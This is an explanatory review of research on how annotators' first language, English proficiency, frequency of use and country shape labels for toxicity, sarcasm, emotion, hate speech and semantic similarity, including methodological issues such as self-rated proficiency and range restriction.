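Liu and colleagues then estimated each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and tested whether these depended on language, age, gender and education. This avoids the problem with the 20 classifiers, since each data point is a person. Language had a significant effect on both measures for attacks and aggression, but only on specificity for toxicity.

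To calculate these estimates, Liu and colleagues treated the majority vote on each comment as its true label. According to Munro, the pool leaned towards non-native speakers. When native speakers flagged a comment that most non-native speakers tolerated, they would often have been outvoted, and the calculation would have counted their flags as false alarms. So this analysis is good evidence that the groups differ, but it cannot show which group was right.

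### Did non-native speakers miss the attacks?

A lower rate of "attack" labels from non-native speakers can mean that they did not understand some attacks, or that they understood them but thought them too mild to count. Al Kuwatly and colleagues assume a failure of understanding when they write "could not capture". They also write that what counts as hateful is always subjective, which makes it hard to say what native speakers are better at.

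Telling another editor to "go play in traffic" is an attack, but a reader who doesn't know the idiom may find it only strange. If the gap between native and non-native annotators were concentrated in comments like this, non-native speakers would be missing the meaning. "You clearly didn't read the article" is easy to understand, but people can reasonably differ over whether it is an attack. If the gap were just as large for plain comments like this, non-native speakers would probably be applying a different standard. Neither Al Kuwatly and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues break the gap down this way.

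The alphas do not help much either, because non-native speakers who all missed the same idioms would still have agreed with each other.

Quality control probably did little to narrow the gap. Annotators had to get at least 70% of the test questions right, and one in ten of the comments they saw afterwards was another test question. Wulczyn and colleagues report that these checks excluded only about the worst 2% of contributors, so they can't have removed many people whose idea of an attack differed sharply from the researchers'.

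### Sarcasm that nobody intended

Researchers can check sarcasm labels against a right answer by asking the person who wrote the text. In *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) asked 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34, to each provide links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The participants' own labels served as the gold labels for these 240 tweets.

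Other people then labelled the tweets. One group consisted of native speakers of the same age, gender and country as the tweet's author. Another group had the same age and gender as the author, but said they were fluent in English and had a different first language. Each tweet got three labels from each group. In one version of the task, annotators saw only the tweet's text. In the other, they got a link and could look at surrounding tweets and the author's profile.

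Oprea and Magdy report precision and recall, from which we can calculate how often each group chose "sarcastic". With both sets of authors combined, each group gave 720 labels in each version, 180 of them for tweets that really were sarcastic.

| Labels | "Sarcastic" in total | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, text only | 188 | 103 | 85 |
| Non-native, text only | 252 | 105 | 147 |
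| Native, with context | 236 | 118 | 118 |
| Non-native, with context | 277 | 125 | 152 |

When they had only the text, native and non-native speakers recognised almost exactly the same amount of real sarcasm. But non-native speakers labelled many more non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic, so their precision was significantly lower than native speakers' for both the British women's tweets (0.491 versus 0.648) and the American men's (0.355 versus 0.460).

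The non-native speakers chose "sarcastic" 64 more times than the native speakers but were right only two more times. A lower threshold for choosing "sarcastic" is not enough to explain this, because it should also have helped them catch more real sarcasm. So they were worse at telling sarcastic tweets from sincere ones, and voting might not correct their errors, since these leaned toward "sarcastic".

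When annotators could see the context, none of the differences between native and non-native speakers was significant, and Oprea and Magdy conclude that context eliminated the effect. But the gap in false alarms shrank mostly because native speakers saw more sarcasm that wasn't there. Their false alarms rose from 85 to 118, while those of non-native speakers hardly changed, from 147 to 152. Perhaps searching someone's timeline for sarcasm makes people more inclined to find it.

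Being a non-native speaker was also no more of a handicap than being older. When British women over 45 who were native speakers read tweets by younger British women, their precision was 0.483 and their recall 0.633. The non-native speakers, who were as young as the writers, had a precision of 0.491 and a recall of 0.622. Both groups may have lacked some of the writers' shared habits and references. The native speakers of the writers' age also came from the same country as the writers, but this probably matters little here, since young American women read the tweets about as well as young British women did.

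Even fluent non-native readers may have trouble with sarcasm, because understanding it depends on implicature, which is what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If a friend looks at a burnt cake and says "Brilliant job!", the listener has to work out that this is a complaint. Oprea and Magdy cite research in which non-native speakers inferred different implicatures than native speakers did, even when the researchers controlled for proficiency.

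Instructions can shift the labels in the opposite direction. In *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm* (2024), Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues showed 300 Reddit comments to 39 non-native speakers, three quarters of them Japanese, and told them to choose "not sarcastic" if unsure. Annotators who follow that rule will mark fewer sincere comments as sarcastic and miss more sarcasm, so the tendency Oprea and Magdy found could disappear from the labels.

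Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues found that their participants had trouble with comments about politics and comments phrased as questions. About a quarter of participants rated their English as weak or worse, and 60% had never heard of Reddit, so some errors may have come from not knowing the site or its topics. The study included no native speakers, so it cannot show a difference between native and non-native annotators.

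### Reading emotion in text

When judging emotion, sharing the author's first language may matter more than being a native English speaker. *Emotion Detection in Non-native English Speakers' Text-Only Messages* cites earlier research suggesting that readers who share the author's native language are better at detecting whether a message is positive or negative. This favours native annotators when the author is a native English speaker, but a Japanese reader might have the advantage when a Japanese author writes in English. The researchers set out to examine this second, less familiar case.

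*How Non-Native English Speakers Perceive the Emotional Valence of Messages* (Hautasaari, Yamashita and Gao, 2019) compared how 28 native English speakers and 28 Japanese non-native speakers interpreted emotional cues in messages by native speakers. The non-native readers all had the same first language, so any difference between the groups could reflect Japanese conventions for expressing emotion as easily as the effort of reading a second language.

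*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares how readers from different dialect backgrounds label emotion in tweets written in African American Vernacular English and General American English. Annotators from the African American English community marked more emotion than outsiders did, except for disgust, which outsiders marked more often in tweets that used the dialect heavily.

The community members marked more emotion than outsiders did, regardless of how much dialect a tweet contained. If outsiders had missed emotion mainly because they could not follow the dialect, the gap should have been small in tweets with little dialect. Something other than comprehension therefore probably contributed to the gap, and the same could be true of the gap in attack labels. The comparison is only a rough one, because the emotion study did not divide annotators by first language.

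Comparisons of emotion labels also need many annotators, because individuals differ so much. In *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand indirect meaning, each of the 15 annotators matched the gold label between 45.0% and 81.7% of the time. The labels split three ways in 31.3% of the scenarios, and annotators often confused both anger and sadness with surprise. With that much variation, two groups drawn at random from the same 15 people could easily differ by several percentage points, so a similar gap between a few native and a few non-native speakers would be weak evidence that language background affects the labels.

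### Politeness, humour and sentiment

The Wikipedia results suggest that non-native speakers might rate comments as less rude than native speakers do, but one kind of irony could have the opposite effect. *The Effect of Emojis on L2 Irony Processing for Chinese EFL Learners* describes "positive irony", in which someone says something negative as praise, such as "You absolute idiot, you fixed it!" Readers who don't know the people or the situation easily take such remarks as impolite, and irony is particularly demanding in a second language. A dataset full of friendly teasing might therefore get more "rude" labels from non-native speakers, even if a dataset of real insults got fewer.

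The obvious datasets for comparing native and non-native annotators, POPQUORN and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, do not record annotators' first language. According to Xu and Jurgens, POPQUORN, which includes ratings of politeness and offensiveness, records its annotators' sex, age, race and education. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus records personality traits.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) lists the annotator details in MultiPICo, a dataset of ironic posts and replies. These details include nationality, and the annotators come from Britain, the United States, Ireland, Australia and India. Nationality is a poor substitute for first language, since an Indian annotator may have grown up speaking English, learned it at school, or both.

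NLPositionality is more promising for checking whether native speakers also flag more text outside Wikipedia. Xu and Jurgens list native language, country, age and education among its annotator details for judgements of toxicity and social acceptability.

The nearest evidence on humour comes from a teaching experiment by Prichard and Rucynski, cited by Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues. Lessons using satirical newspaper headlines made non-native speakers significantly better at detecting sarcasm. Native speakers in the control group got worse after explicit instruction. This suggests that a short training exercise could change how annotators label satire, but it does not show whether native and non-native speakers find different things funny.

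Yoo and colleagues compared learners with native speakers directly on sentiment, and the learners matched the gold labels about 10 percentage points less often. That figure combines errors in both directions, so it doesn't show whether learners tend to read a lukewarm review as more positive or more negative than native speakers do. A majority vote would probably remove the errors unless they consistently leaned one way.

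More evidence on sarcasm may come from a University of Bristol study in which participants read tweets and judge whether they are sarcastic. In June 2026, Li invited native speakers to join the study through *First and Second Language Learner's Understanding and Production of Online Sarcasm* (Li, 2026).

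## Do English level and frequency of use predict labels better than native status?

English level seems to predict mistakes better than native status does when some annotators are beginners. In the results so far, a higher level makes little difference from intermediate upwards, although native speakers still do somewhat better. Nobody appears to have tested whether labels differ with how often annotators use English.

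### Beginners and everyone else

Yoo and colleagues sorted their 36 learners into basic (A1–A2), intermediate (B1–B2) and advanced (C1–C2) groups. For English, they assigned learners to the upper two groups by their score on the TOEFL exam, and required at least 110 out of 120 for the advanced group. Basic learners only had to describe themselves as basic, since many beginners have never taken an official test.

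| Average score out of 10, all languages | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Entailment | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Named entities | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading comprehension | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

On sentiment and reading comprehension, intermediate learners scored 1.3 points higher than basic learners, roughly twice the gap between intermediate learners and native speakers. For these tasks, knowing that an annotator is a basic learner is more useful than knowing that they are non-native.

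The results on the other two tasks look odd, since basic learners did better than advanced learners on entailment, and advanced learners came last on names. This is probably chance. The 36 learners were divided among three languages, three levels, two kinds of help and two pairs of tasks, with one person per combination, so each learner score in the table comes from only six people. The same six advanced learners did both entailment and names, so one or two careless people could have lowered both scores. The gold labels for entailment were also often doubtful, and reading better does not help an annotator match a doubtful label.

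Excluding the basic-level learners raises the learners' average from 7.48 to 7.66. This closes only about a sixth of the gap with native speakers, who averaged 8.53.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the machine translations that half the learners used. Advanced learners who had a translation averaged 7.31, while those who had the original text and a dictionary averaged 7.99, about half a point below native speakers. Yoo and colleagues did not find the difference between the two learner groups significant. But the dictionary users worked more like ordinary annotators, and their scores rose with level, from 7.40 for basic learners to 7.86 for intermediate and 7.99 for advanced ones.

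Basic learners tended to fail on complex items, whereas intermediate and advanced learners did about equally well whatever the complexity. Yoo and colleagues calculated complexity mainly from text length, vocabulary variety and the number of conjunctions. By that measure "break a leg" is very easy, so the result does not show that intermediate learners cope with idioms as well as advanced learners do.

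Vocabulary may explain why the intermediate and advanced learners were so similar. Before each session, learners answered ten questions about words in the texts they would label. Basic learners averaged 7.29 correct answers, intermediate learners 8.93 and advanced learners 9.32. If intermediate learners already knew nearly all the words, advanced learners had little room to do better.

It is still unclear whether the native speakers did better because they are native or just because they know more of the language. They took the same tests as the learners, but Yoo and colleagues report scores only for the learners. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare native and non-native annotators with the same test score.

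For judgements such as whether a comment is an attack, there is not even a comparison by English level. The Wikipedia data do not record how well annotators knew English.

### How researchers measure level

A test certificate is the most objective evidence of someone's English, but many annotators do not have one. A certificate may also be years old, and a total TOEFL score includes speaking and writing, which most labelling tasks hardly require.

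Short tests are a cheaper option. The best known, LexTALE, takes about five minutes. Test-takers see 40 English words and 20 invented ones, such as "proom", and decide which are real. *The LexTALE as a measure of L2 global proficiency* (Puig-Mayenco, Chaouch-Orozco and colleagues, 2023) found at least 551 studies that had used LexTALE, often as a measure of general proficiency.

LexTALE is not a very good measure of general English proficiency. Puig-Mayenco and colleagues gave LexTALE and a 60-question placement test to 266 Chinese and 288 Spanish speakers. The two scores correlated at 0.36 among the Chinese speakers and 0.26 among the Spanish speakers. The original validation had found a correlation of 0.60 for Dutch speakers, but only about 0.30 for Korean speakers. LexTALE may still be a reasonable test of vocabulary, which could matter more for labelling than general proficiency does.

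The cheapest way to measure people's English level is to ask them to rate themselves, either on the CEFR levels or on a numbered scale. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (Li and Zhang, 2021) combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.466 between self-ratings and performance. Self-ratings therefore account for about 22% of the variation in performance (0.466 squared).

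Riedler and colleagues cite this meta-analysis when they call self-ratings a generally appropriate approximation of people's skills. That seems generous for judging individuals, though a self-rating is better than no measure.

Li and Zhang found that the correlation also depended on how researchers asked, including the criteria people were given, whether they had training and how many questions they answered. The number of points on the scale made no significant difference, so replacing a six-point scale with a ten-point one is unlikely to help.

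Self-ratings can also rise faster than skill. Over six days of annotating, basic learners in Yoo and colleagues' study raised their average self-rating from 0.57 to 1.29. Learners' scores on standardised test questions rose by only about 4% between the first and last sessions.

Some researchers ask people at what age they started learning English. Most people can answer fairly accurately, but like native status, the answer describes their history rather than their current ability. Someone who started at six and stopped at sixteen may read English much worse than someone who started at twenty and moved to London.

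### When a seven is worth less than a seven

Speakers of different first languages can use the same scale differently. *When a seven is not a seven* (Tomoschuk, Ferreira and Gollan, 2019) compared how 992 Spanish–English and 223 Chinese–English bilingual students rated their own proficiency, from 1 ("almost none") to 7 ("like a native speaker"), with how many of 68 pictures they could name.

Students who rated their spoken Chinese 7 named an average of 59.0 pictures in Chinese, while students who rated their Spanish 7 named 50.9 in Spanish. Among those who chose 3, the Spanish average was higher, at 42.1 pictures compared with 30.1 for Chinese.

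Those figures are not for English, but the groups also differed in English. At the same self-rating, Spanish–English bilinguals generally named more pictures in English than Chinese–English bilinguals did, although the groups converged at the top of the scale. Bias in the picture test probably does not explain this gap. In a separate comparison with interviews scored by a trained examiner, Tomoschuk and colleagues found no sign that the test favoured either group.

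Researchers suspect that people judge their own language ability by comparing themselves with those around them. Students who had grown up in the United States with a Chinese-speaking parent rated their Chinese generously relative to what they could name, while recent immigrants from China rated theirs strictly. *Predicting naming scores from language history* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which Spanish-dominant bilinguals rated themselves more strictly than English-dominant bilinguals with the same measured proficiency. Predictions of naming scores improved when the researchers combined self-ratings with less subjective questions.

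Annotator groups with the same self-rated proficiency may still differ in measured proficiency, which matters for any study that claims to compare groups "at the same level". Tomoschuk and colleagues gave each student a simulated reaction time that depended only on the student's picture-naming score in Chinese or Spanish, plus random noise. They then drew 40 students from each group who had all rated themselves 7 in that language, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The two groups' simulated reaction times differed significantly in 89.1% of the draws.

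Choosing students by their score on the picture test helped only when the minimum score was high. A significant difference still appeared in 68.3% of draws with a minimum of 75%, but in 4.9% with a minimum of 88%, which is about what chance alone would produce.

The distortion would probably be smaller among annotators who all rate their English at 7, since the two groups' English scores converged at that rating. Picture naming also tests whether people can produce words, while annotators only have to recognise them. Still, controlling for self-rated English does not necessarily control for actual proficiency.

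### Twenty-one good readers

Riedler and colleagues' entailment study has the kind of annotator data that could link proficiency to labels. Of the 22 people recruited, 14 were master's students in computer science and eight were researchers, including three of the paper's authors. One person was removed for poor performance. The remaining 21 included seven native speakers of Italian and five of German.

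Nobody rated their own reading below 5 out of 6, so the average of 5.71 means fifteen people chose 6 and six chose 5.

Riedler and colleagues did not test whether these ratings were related to the labels. They analysed patterns across the whole pool and left differences between annotators to future work. A test would have been weak anyway, because it would have compared fifteen people who called their reading excellent with six who called it nearly excellent, and some of the six may just have been modest. The annotators could also look up words, which would have hidden some gaps in their vocabulary.

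The age at which they began learning English varied much more, from 3 to 14, so it would be a more promising predictor to test in these data.

The study also included too few weak readers to show whether such readers would disagree about entailment more often, or in a different direction.

### How a narrow range hides an effect

Statisticians call this problem range restriction. If nearly everyone in a pool is at C1 or C2, there is almost no variation in level to reveal its effect. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts success much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, than among the general public.

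If researchers select people by level, and the relationship between level and accuracy is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the pool is:

r(pool) = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all users of English, and u is the standard deviation of levels in the pool divided by the standard deviation among all users.

Suppose that level and labelling accuracy have a correlation of 0.40 among all users, whose levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 CEFR steps. In the annotator pool, four fifths of people are at C2 and one fifth at C1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. Then u is one third, and the correlation in the pool is:

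(0.40 × 0.333) ÷ √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.111) ≈ 0.14

Unreliable self-ratings weaken the expected correlation further. If the errors in people's ratings are unrelated to how they label, the expected correlation is multiplied by the correlation between their ratings and their real level. Li and Zhang's average for the latter is 0.466, which would reduce the expected correlation from 0.14 to about 0.07.

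The last column shows how many annotators a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

| Invented example | Correlation | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| All levels, measured perfectly | 0.40 | 47 |
| Mostly C2, measured perfectly | 0.14 | about 380 |
| Mostly C2, self-rated | 0.07 | about 1,700 |

So a study with 21 fluent annotators could easily find nothing even if level mattered a great deal among English users as a whole.

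Real data don't follow the formula neatly. When Puig-Mayenco and colleagues split their Chinese speakers by level, the correlation between LexTALE and the placement test fell from 0.36 overall to 0.34 among advanced learners and 0.12 among intermediate ones. Among Spanish speakers, the correlation was 0.26 overall, 0.25 among advanced learners and 0.31 among intermediate ones, though the last figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 57 people.

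Range restriction also doesn't justify assuming that a hidden effect exists. Yoo and colleagues' results suggest a curve that flattens at intermediate level, so there may be little effect to find between C1 and C2. If a dataset's annotators are all at C1 or C2, a weak correlation within that pool is reassuring for that dataset, but it would be a mistake to conclude that level doesn't matter and then recruit people at A2.

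### How often someone uses English

Frequency of use is harder to assess because no study seems to compare it with annotators' labels. Bilingualism researchers do ask about it, for example by having people estimate what share of an average day they spend in each language.

Frequency of use is probably largely a measure of level, since people who use English a lot tend to get better at it. Tomoschuk and colleagues cite work by Marian and colleagues in which current use and self-rated proficiency in the weaker language together best predicted test performance. A study that found frequent users labelled more accurately, but did not measure their level, would not show that frequency matters independently of level.

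Frequency of use could still improve predictions for text with slang and current idiom, which exams largely leave out. An engineer who passed a C2 exam in 2010 and has since read only technical manuals may not know that "mid" can mean mediocre, while a B2 speaker who spends every evening in English-language gaming chats probably does. The B2 speaker may well be the better annotator for social media posts.

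Regular use may also teach people how strong a word is. Dewaele (2016), in *Thirty shades of offensiveness*, asked 1,159 native and 1,165 non-native users of English about 30 negative words, from mild to extremely offensive. Non-native users overestimated the offensiveness of most of the words, but not of the most offensive one, possibly because people who have rarely heard friends use a mild insult with each other do not know how mild it is.

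This seems to contradict the finding that non-native speakers flagged fewer attacks in the Wikipedia comments, but both can be true. Dewaele's participants judged words on their own, whereas a comment can be an attack without containing a rude word. A reader who overrates "idiot" may still miss a sarcastic put-down. So researchers should not assume that people who seldom use English will always give milder ratings, since they may judge friendly swearing too harshly and polite contempt too leniently.

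The kind of English people use may matter more than how many hours they use it. Yoo and colleagues asked participants whether they were more familiar with colloquial or formal texts, but they break down their results by English level and not by these answers. A useful test would give both slang-filled posts and formal prose to annotators whose English level had been measured. If frequent users of informal English did better than others at the same level, but only on the posts, that would be good evidence that use matters separately from level. If they had the same advantage on both, it would more likely come from a difference in general English that the level test had missed.

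## Is the cause the language, or the country and culture?

The cause could often be either. People who learned English as a second language usually grew up in a different country from native speakers, so their labels may differ because of their norms rather than their English. Annotators from different countries disagree about hate speech even when they are all reading in their first language. One study gave the same people the same texts in two languages and found that they were no less consistent when the language changed, but consistency is a weak test of whether their judgement shifted.

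### What travels with a first language

Suppose a native speaker in Ohio labels a comment as an attack, and an annotator in Vietnam who learned English at school does not. There are several possible reasons:

- The Vietnamese annotator missed an idiom.
- She understood the words, but they have less emotional force for her in a second language.
- She grew up with different ideas about what counts as an attack.
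- The platform attracts young graduates in Vietnam and older people in Ohio, and the two annotators differ in age and education.

Only the first two are effects of language. The others would remain even if her English were perfect. Al Kuwatly and colleagues in effect assumed the first when they interpreted the Wikipedia labels.

Recruitment often ties language to country. For *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), the Japanese annotators had to live in Japan and the Chinese annotators in China, while the English annotators had to be native speakers but could live anywhere. With three people per language, a gap between the Japanese and English groups could reflect language, country or the individual annotators.

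*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses labels for sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Of the 347 people who labelled Spanish tweets, 64% came from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of the 302 who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking ones. Annotators were less likely to label the English tweets "sexist". Unfamiliar idioms and culture might explain this, as might Spanish grammar, which marks gender more explicitly. The English tweets may also have been less sexist.

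Education can be just as hard to separate from language. Riedler and colleagues' annotators were students and researchers, most of them non-native speakers. If their labels differed from those of native-speaking crowdworkers, the difference could come from first language, years of study, or both.

Researchers can adjust for annotators' age and education if they recorded them. Adjusting for country is harder because it requires native and non-native speakers from the same country. If a dataset's native speakers are all American and its non-native speakers all come from other countries, no statistical method can separate the effect of language from the effect of country.

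Different comparisons remove different explanations:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Native and non-native speakers read English | The texts | English skill, country, education, recruitment |
| One person reads a text in two languages | The person | The reader's command of each language, the wording |
| Native English speakers from several countries read English | The texts, native status | Country, variety of English |
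| People in several countries each read their first language | Native status | Country, language, wording |
| People with one first language but different levels of English read English | The texts, first language | English skill, education, time abroad |

### Do words carry less force in a second language?

Psychologists have found that people sometimes make different choices in a second language, a pattern called the foreign language effect. The best-known experiments use a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues reported that people were more willing to push the man when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. This may be because a language learned in classrooms stirs less emotion than one learned at home, or because people deliberate more when reading takes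 effort.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) suggest in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* that the effect could also change hate speech labels. They cite early work by Dewaele in which multilingual people perceived swearwords and taboo words as weaker in their second language. They also cite Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura's meta-analysis of the effect on moral judgment, "Not all bilinguals are the same". Its title suggests that a result from one group of bilinguals may not carry over to another.

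The early work on swearwords compares a person's reactions in their first and second languages, while Dewaele's later survey, in which non-native users overrated most of the negative English words, compares people with different first languages. The two results can both be true. A German speaker might find an English insult weaker than its German equivalent (5 out of 10 versus 7) but still stronger than a native English speaker finds it (4). So the foreign language effect does not by itself predict that non-native annotators will be more lenient than native ones.

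### The same person in two languages

Abercrombie and colleagues used Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to recruit 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. The texts were 96 comments from the Fox News website, some hateful and some harmless. Expert translators produced the German versions by correcting machine translations.

In the first round, each annotator labelled 48 comments in English and 48 in German as hateful or not hateful. At least two weeks later, they labelled all 96 again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The results include only the 22 people who passed every attention check, out of the 28 who finished.

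This design compares each person's judgements across languages, so their country, upbringing and education cannot explain a difference between the languages. If reading in a second language changes judgements, people should contradict themselves more often when the language changes than when it stays the same.

| First reading, then second | Labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| English, then English | 71.6% |
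| German, then German | 72.9% |
| English, then German | 77.2% |
| German, then English | 76.6% |

The 22 annotators contradicted themselves slightly less when the language changed. Their labels matched 76.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the language stayed the same. Only eight annotators were more consistent within one language.

Annotators were more consistent on comments that changed language, more likely because those comments were easier to judge than because switching languages helped. In one analysis, Abercrombie and colleagues treat "different language" as a property of the comment, which implies that the same comments changed language for every annotator. The two conditions then contain different comments, and that difference could easily produce a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

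Individual annotators varied far more, matching their own earlier labels between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%. The order of the two answers varied, so the person at 20.0% may have mixed them up.

### Why consistency can miss a shift

Agreement between a person's labels is also a poor way to detect a modest lean in one direction. Suppose an annotator would call a comment hateful with probability p when reading German and q when reading English. If the two readings are independent, two German labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one German and one English label match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Compared with the average of the two same-language conditions, changing language lowers the expected agreement by:

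(p − q)²

If annotators called a comment hateful 50% of the time in German but 40% in English, agreement would fall by only one percentage point, which is too little for this experiment to detect. Each condition had about 1,056 pairs of labels (22 people times 48 comments), and even if the pairs were independent, chance would typically move the gap between the conditions by about two points.

Agreement would drop more if the shift were concentrated in a few comments. For example, if annotators always called a tenth of the comments hateful in German and never in English, and judged the rest the same way in both languages, agreement would fall by ten points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against large reversals on many comments, but weak evidence against annotators being slightly less likely to call comments hateful in English across the board.

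A better measure is the share of "hateful" labels that the same comments received in each language. Abercrombie and colleagues report only agreement when they compare languages, but they published the individual labels, so other researchers could calculate this share. A ten-point shift should be easy to see in the 48 comments that changed language.

Translation is a further problem. The annotators agreed with each other slightly less in German (an average kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.29 in English), although German was their first language. Their majority votes also matched the original labels less often in German (68.9%, compared with 74.0% in English). Two native English speakers had assigned those original labels. Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that translation made some comments more ambiguous. That could offset any advantage of reading in a first language.

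The annotators were also all fluent and all German, so the results give little evidence of how a B1 reader labels English, or of how German and American annotators would differ on the same English comment.

### Native speakers from different countries

Researchers can take the opposite approach and recruit native English speakers from several countries. If their labels still differ by country, speaking English as a second language cannot be the reason.

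CREHate (Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a set of English posts labelled for hate speech by annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) report in *Multi3Hate* that the annotators' nationality significantly influenced the labels.

The 56.2% figure alone overstates the role of culture, because each country's label comes from a small group, and five small groups from a single country would not always agree either. "English speaker" is also a loose category in Singapore and South Africa, where many people grow up with more than one language. CREHate shows that country matters among people who use English, but it does not fully rule out the effect of language background.

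Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues used a stricter rule in their irony study, *EPIC*, where all annotators reported English as a first language. The dataset contains 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Of the 76 people hired, 74 passed the attention checks, with 14 or 15 from each country. The annotators labelled replies from all five countries, so no group worked only on its own variety of English.

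Frenda and colleagues then measured how well each annotator agreed with the overall majority. Irish annotators had an average kappa of 0.500 and Indian annotators 0.413, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062). The average was 0.414 for annotators who identified as Asian and 0.493 for those who identified as white (p = 0.026). The second difference is weak evidence at best, because there were only 18 Asian annotators and several possible comparisons.

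The gap could still involve language. Indian and Irish English differ in vocabulary and idiom, and an Indian native speaker may find irony in an Irish Reddit thread harder to follow than an Irish reader would. The Indian group also may not represent India, because Prolific had no available annotators living there and Frenda and colleagues instead recruited Indian nationals who lived elsewhere.

They also trained a separate classifier on each country's labels and compared the predictions on the same test set. The Australian and Indian classifiers agreed most often, on 97% of the exchanges, and the British and Irish ones least often, on 88%. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if cultural distance drove the labels.

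But the classifiers' predictions may not show how far the annotators agreed. Fewer than a quarter of the exchanges with a clear majority were labelled ironic, so two classifiers that rarely predict irony will agree on most of them, even if their annotators disagreed. Classifiers trained on labels from different age groups agreed less, on between 71% and 87% of the exchanges, so country does not seem to have been the main division in these data.

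### When everyone reads a first language

*Multi3Hate* extends the comparison beyond English. Bui and colleagues produced each of 300 internet memes in five languages. At least five native speakers from one country labelled each version: Americans for English, Germans for German, Mexicans for Spanish, Indians for Hindi, and Chinese people for Mandarin. They had to have spent most of their lives in that country and identify only with its culture.

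On average, two countries' majority labels agreed on 74% of memes. To find out how much disagreement to expect by chance, Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five annotations per meme from all the countries. These groups agreed on 79% of memes on average. The United States and India agreed on only 67%, far less than expected by chance.

| Country | Memes labelled hate speech |
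|---|---|
| United States | 51% |
| Mexico | 55% |
| Germany | 59% |
| India | 60% |
| China | 63% |

No one was reading in a second language, so limited English cannot explain these gaps. But language and country varied together, and a caption may sound harsher in Hindi than in English even when translated accurately.

Comparing the United States with Germany suggests that a change of language does not always cause much disagreement. The two countries' labels matched on 78% of memes, about as often as those of random groups. German annotators still labelled more memes as hate speech, which is another case where an ordinary level of agreement hides a difference in rates.

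Bui and colleagues also asked seven Hindi–English bilinguals with ties to both India and the United States to explain why annotators from the two countries disagreed. They attributed only 5.2% of the disagreements to language errors, 10.3% to ambiguous annotation, and the remaining 84.6% to themes such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries.

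The figure for language errors is probably lower than it would be for ordinary posts, because Bui and colleagues removed memes that relied on wordplay and two native speakers checked each translation. Non-native annotators reading unfiltered English text have to interpret puns and slang without that help. The explanations are also after-the-fact guesses by people other than the original annotators.

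Disagreement varied by topic, which also suggests that cultural norms played a role. Average agreement was 78% for memes about religion but 61% for memes about transgender people, and annotators from the United States and China agreed on only 42% of the latter. Poor translation or comprehension would more likely lower agreement on every topic. However, the memes about transgender people used only three of the dataset's 45 images, so a few unusual memes could account for much of the gap.

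### One first language, different levels of English

Culture can affect labels less when annotators judge what sentences mean. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked people to rate how similar pairs of English sentences were, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The sentences were translations from a Chinese dataset, and other annotators had already rated the Chinese versions.

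Five of the people who rated the English versions were native English speakers. The other fifteen spoke Mandarin as their first language. Five of them were professional translators, five were students living overseas and five were general users. Each person rated 200 pairs.

The translators' ratings followed a pattern similar to the native English speakers'. The general users' ratings looked more like those of Chinese speakers who had read the Chinese versions, and the students' fell in between. English skill explains these differences better than a Chinese upbringing, which should have made the translators' ratings resemble the general users'. However, the translators also had professional training in comparing meanings.

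Wang and colleagues suspect that some general users put the English sentences through translation software and rated the Chinese result. If so, these users judged a different text because their English was weak. Requiring native speakers would prevent this, but so would hiring translators.

The evidence is thin because each group had only five people, and the comparison between groups rests mainly on plots of each pair's average rating and spread. Wang and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of the English versions were from those of the Chinese ones. In one half of the data, the distance was 0.69 with only the native English speakers and fell to 0.38 as they added the translators, then the students and then the general users. Part of that fall may be unrelated to English, since twenty raters give a smoother spread of ratings than five.

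### More variation between people than between countries

Country may also be a minor influence compared with individual differences. For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings from crowdworkers in 50 countries, who all scored the same social media comments. The differences between countries were highly significant, but individual raters varied more than countries did.

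As with the emotion labels, such variation makes comparisons of small groups hard to trust. Suppose people's average toxicity ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the two groups do not differ in the wider population. Chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 1.3 points with five people per group, and about 0.3 points with 100 per group.

Country can still affect gold labels, because using many annotators evens out individual differences but not a bias that most people from one country share.

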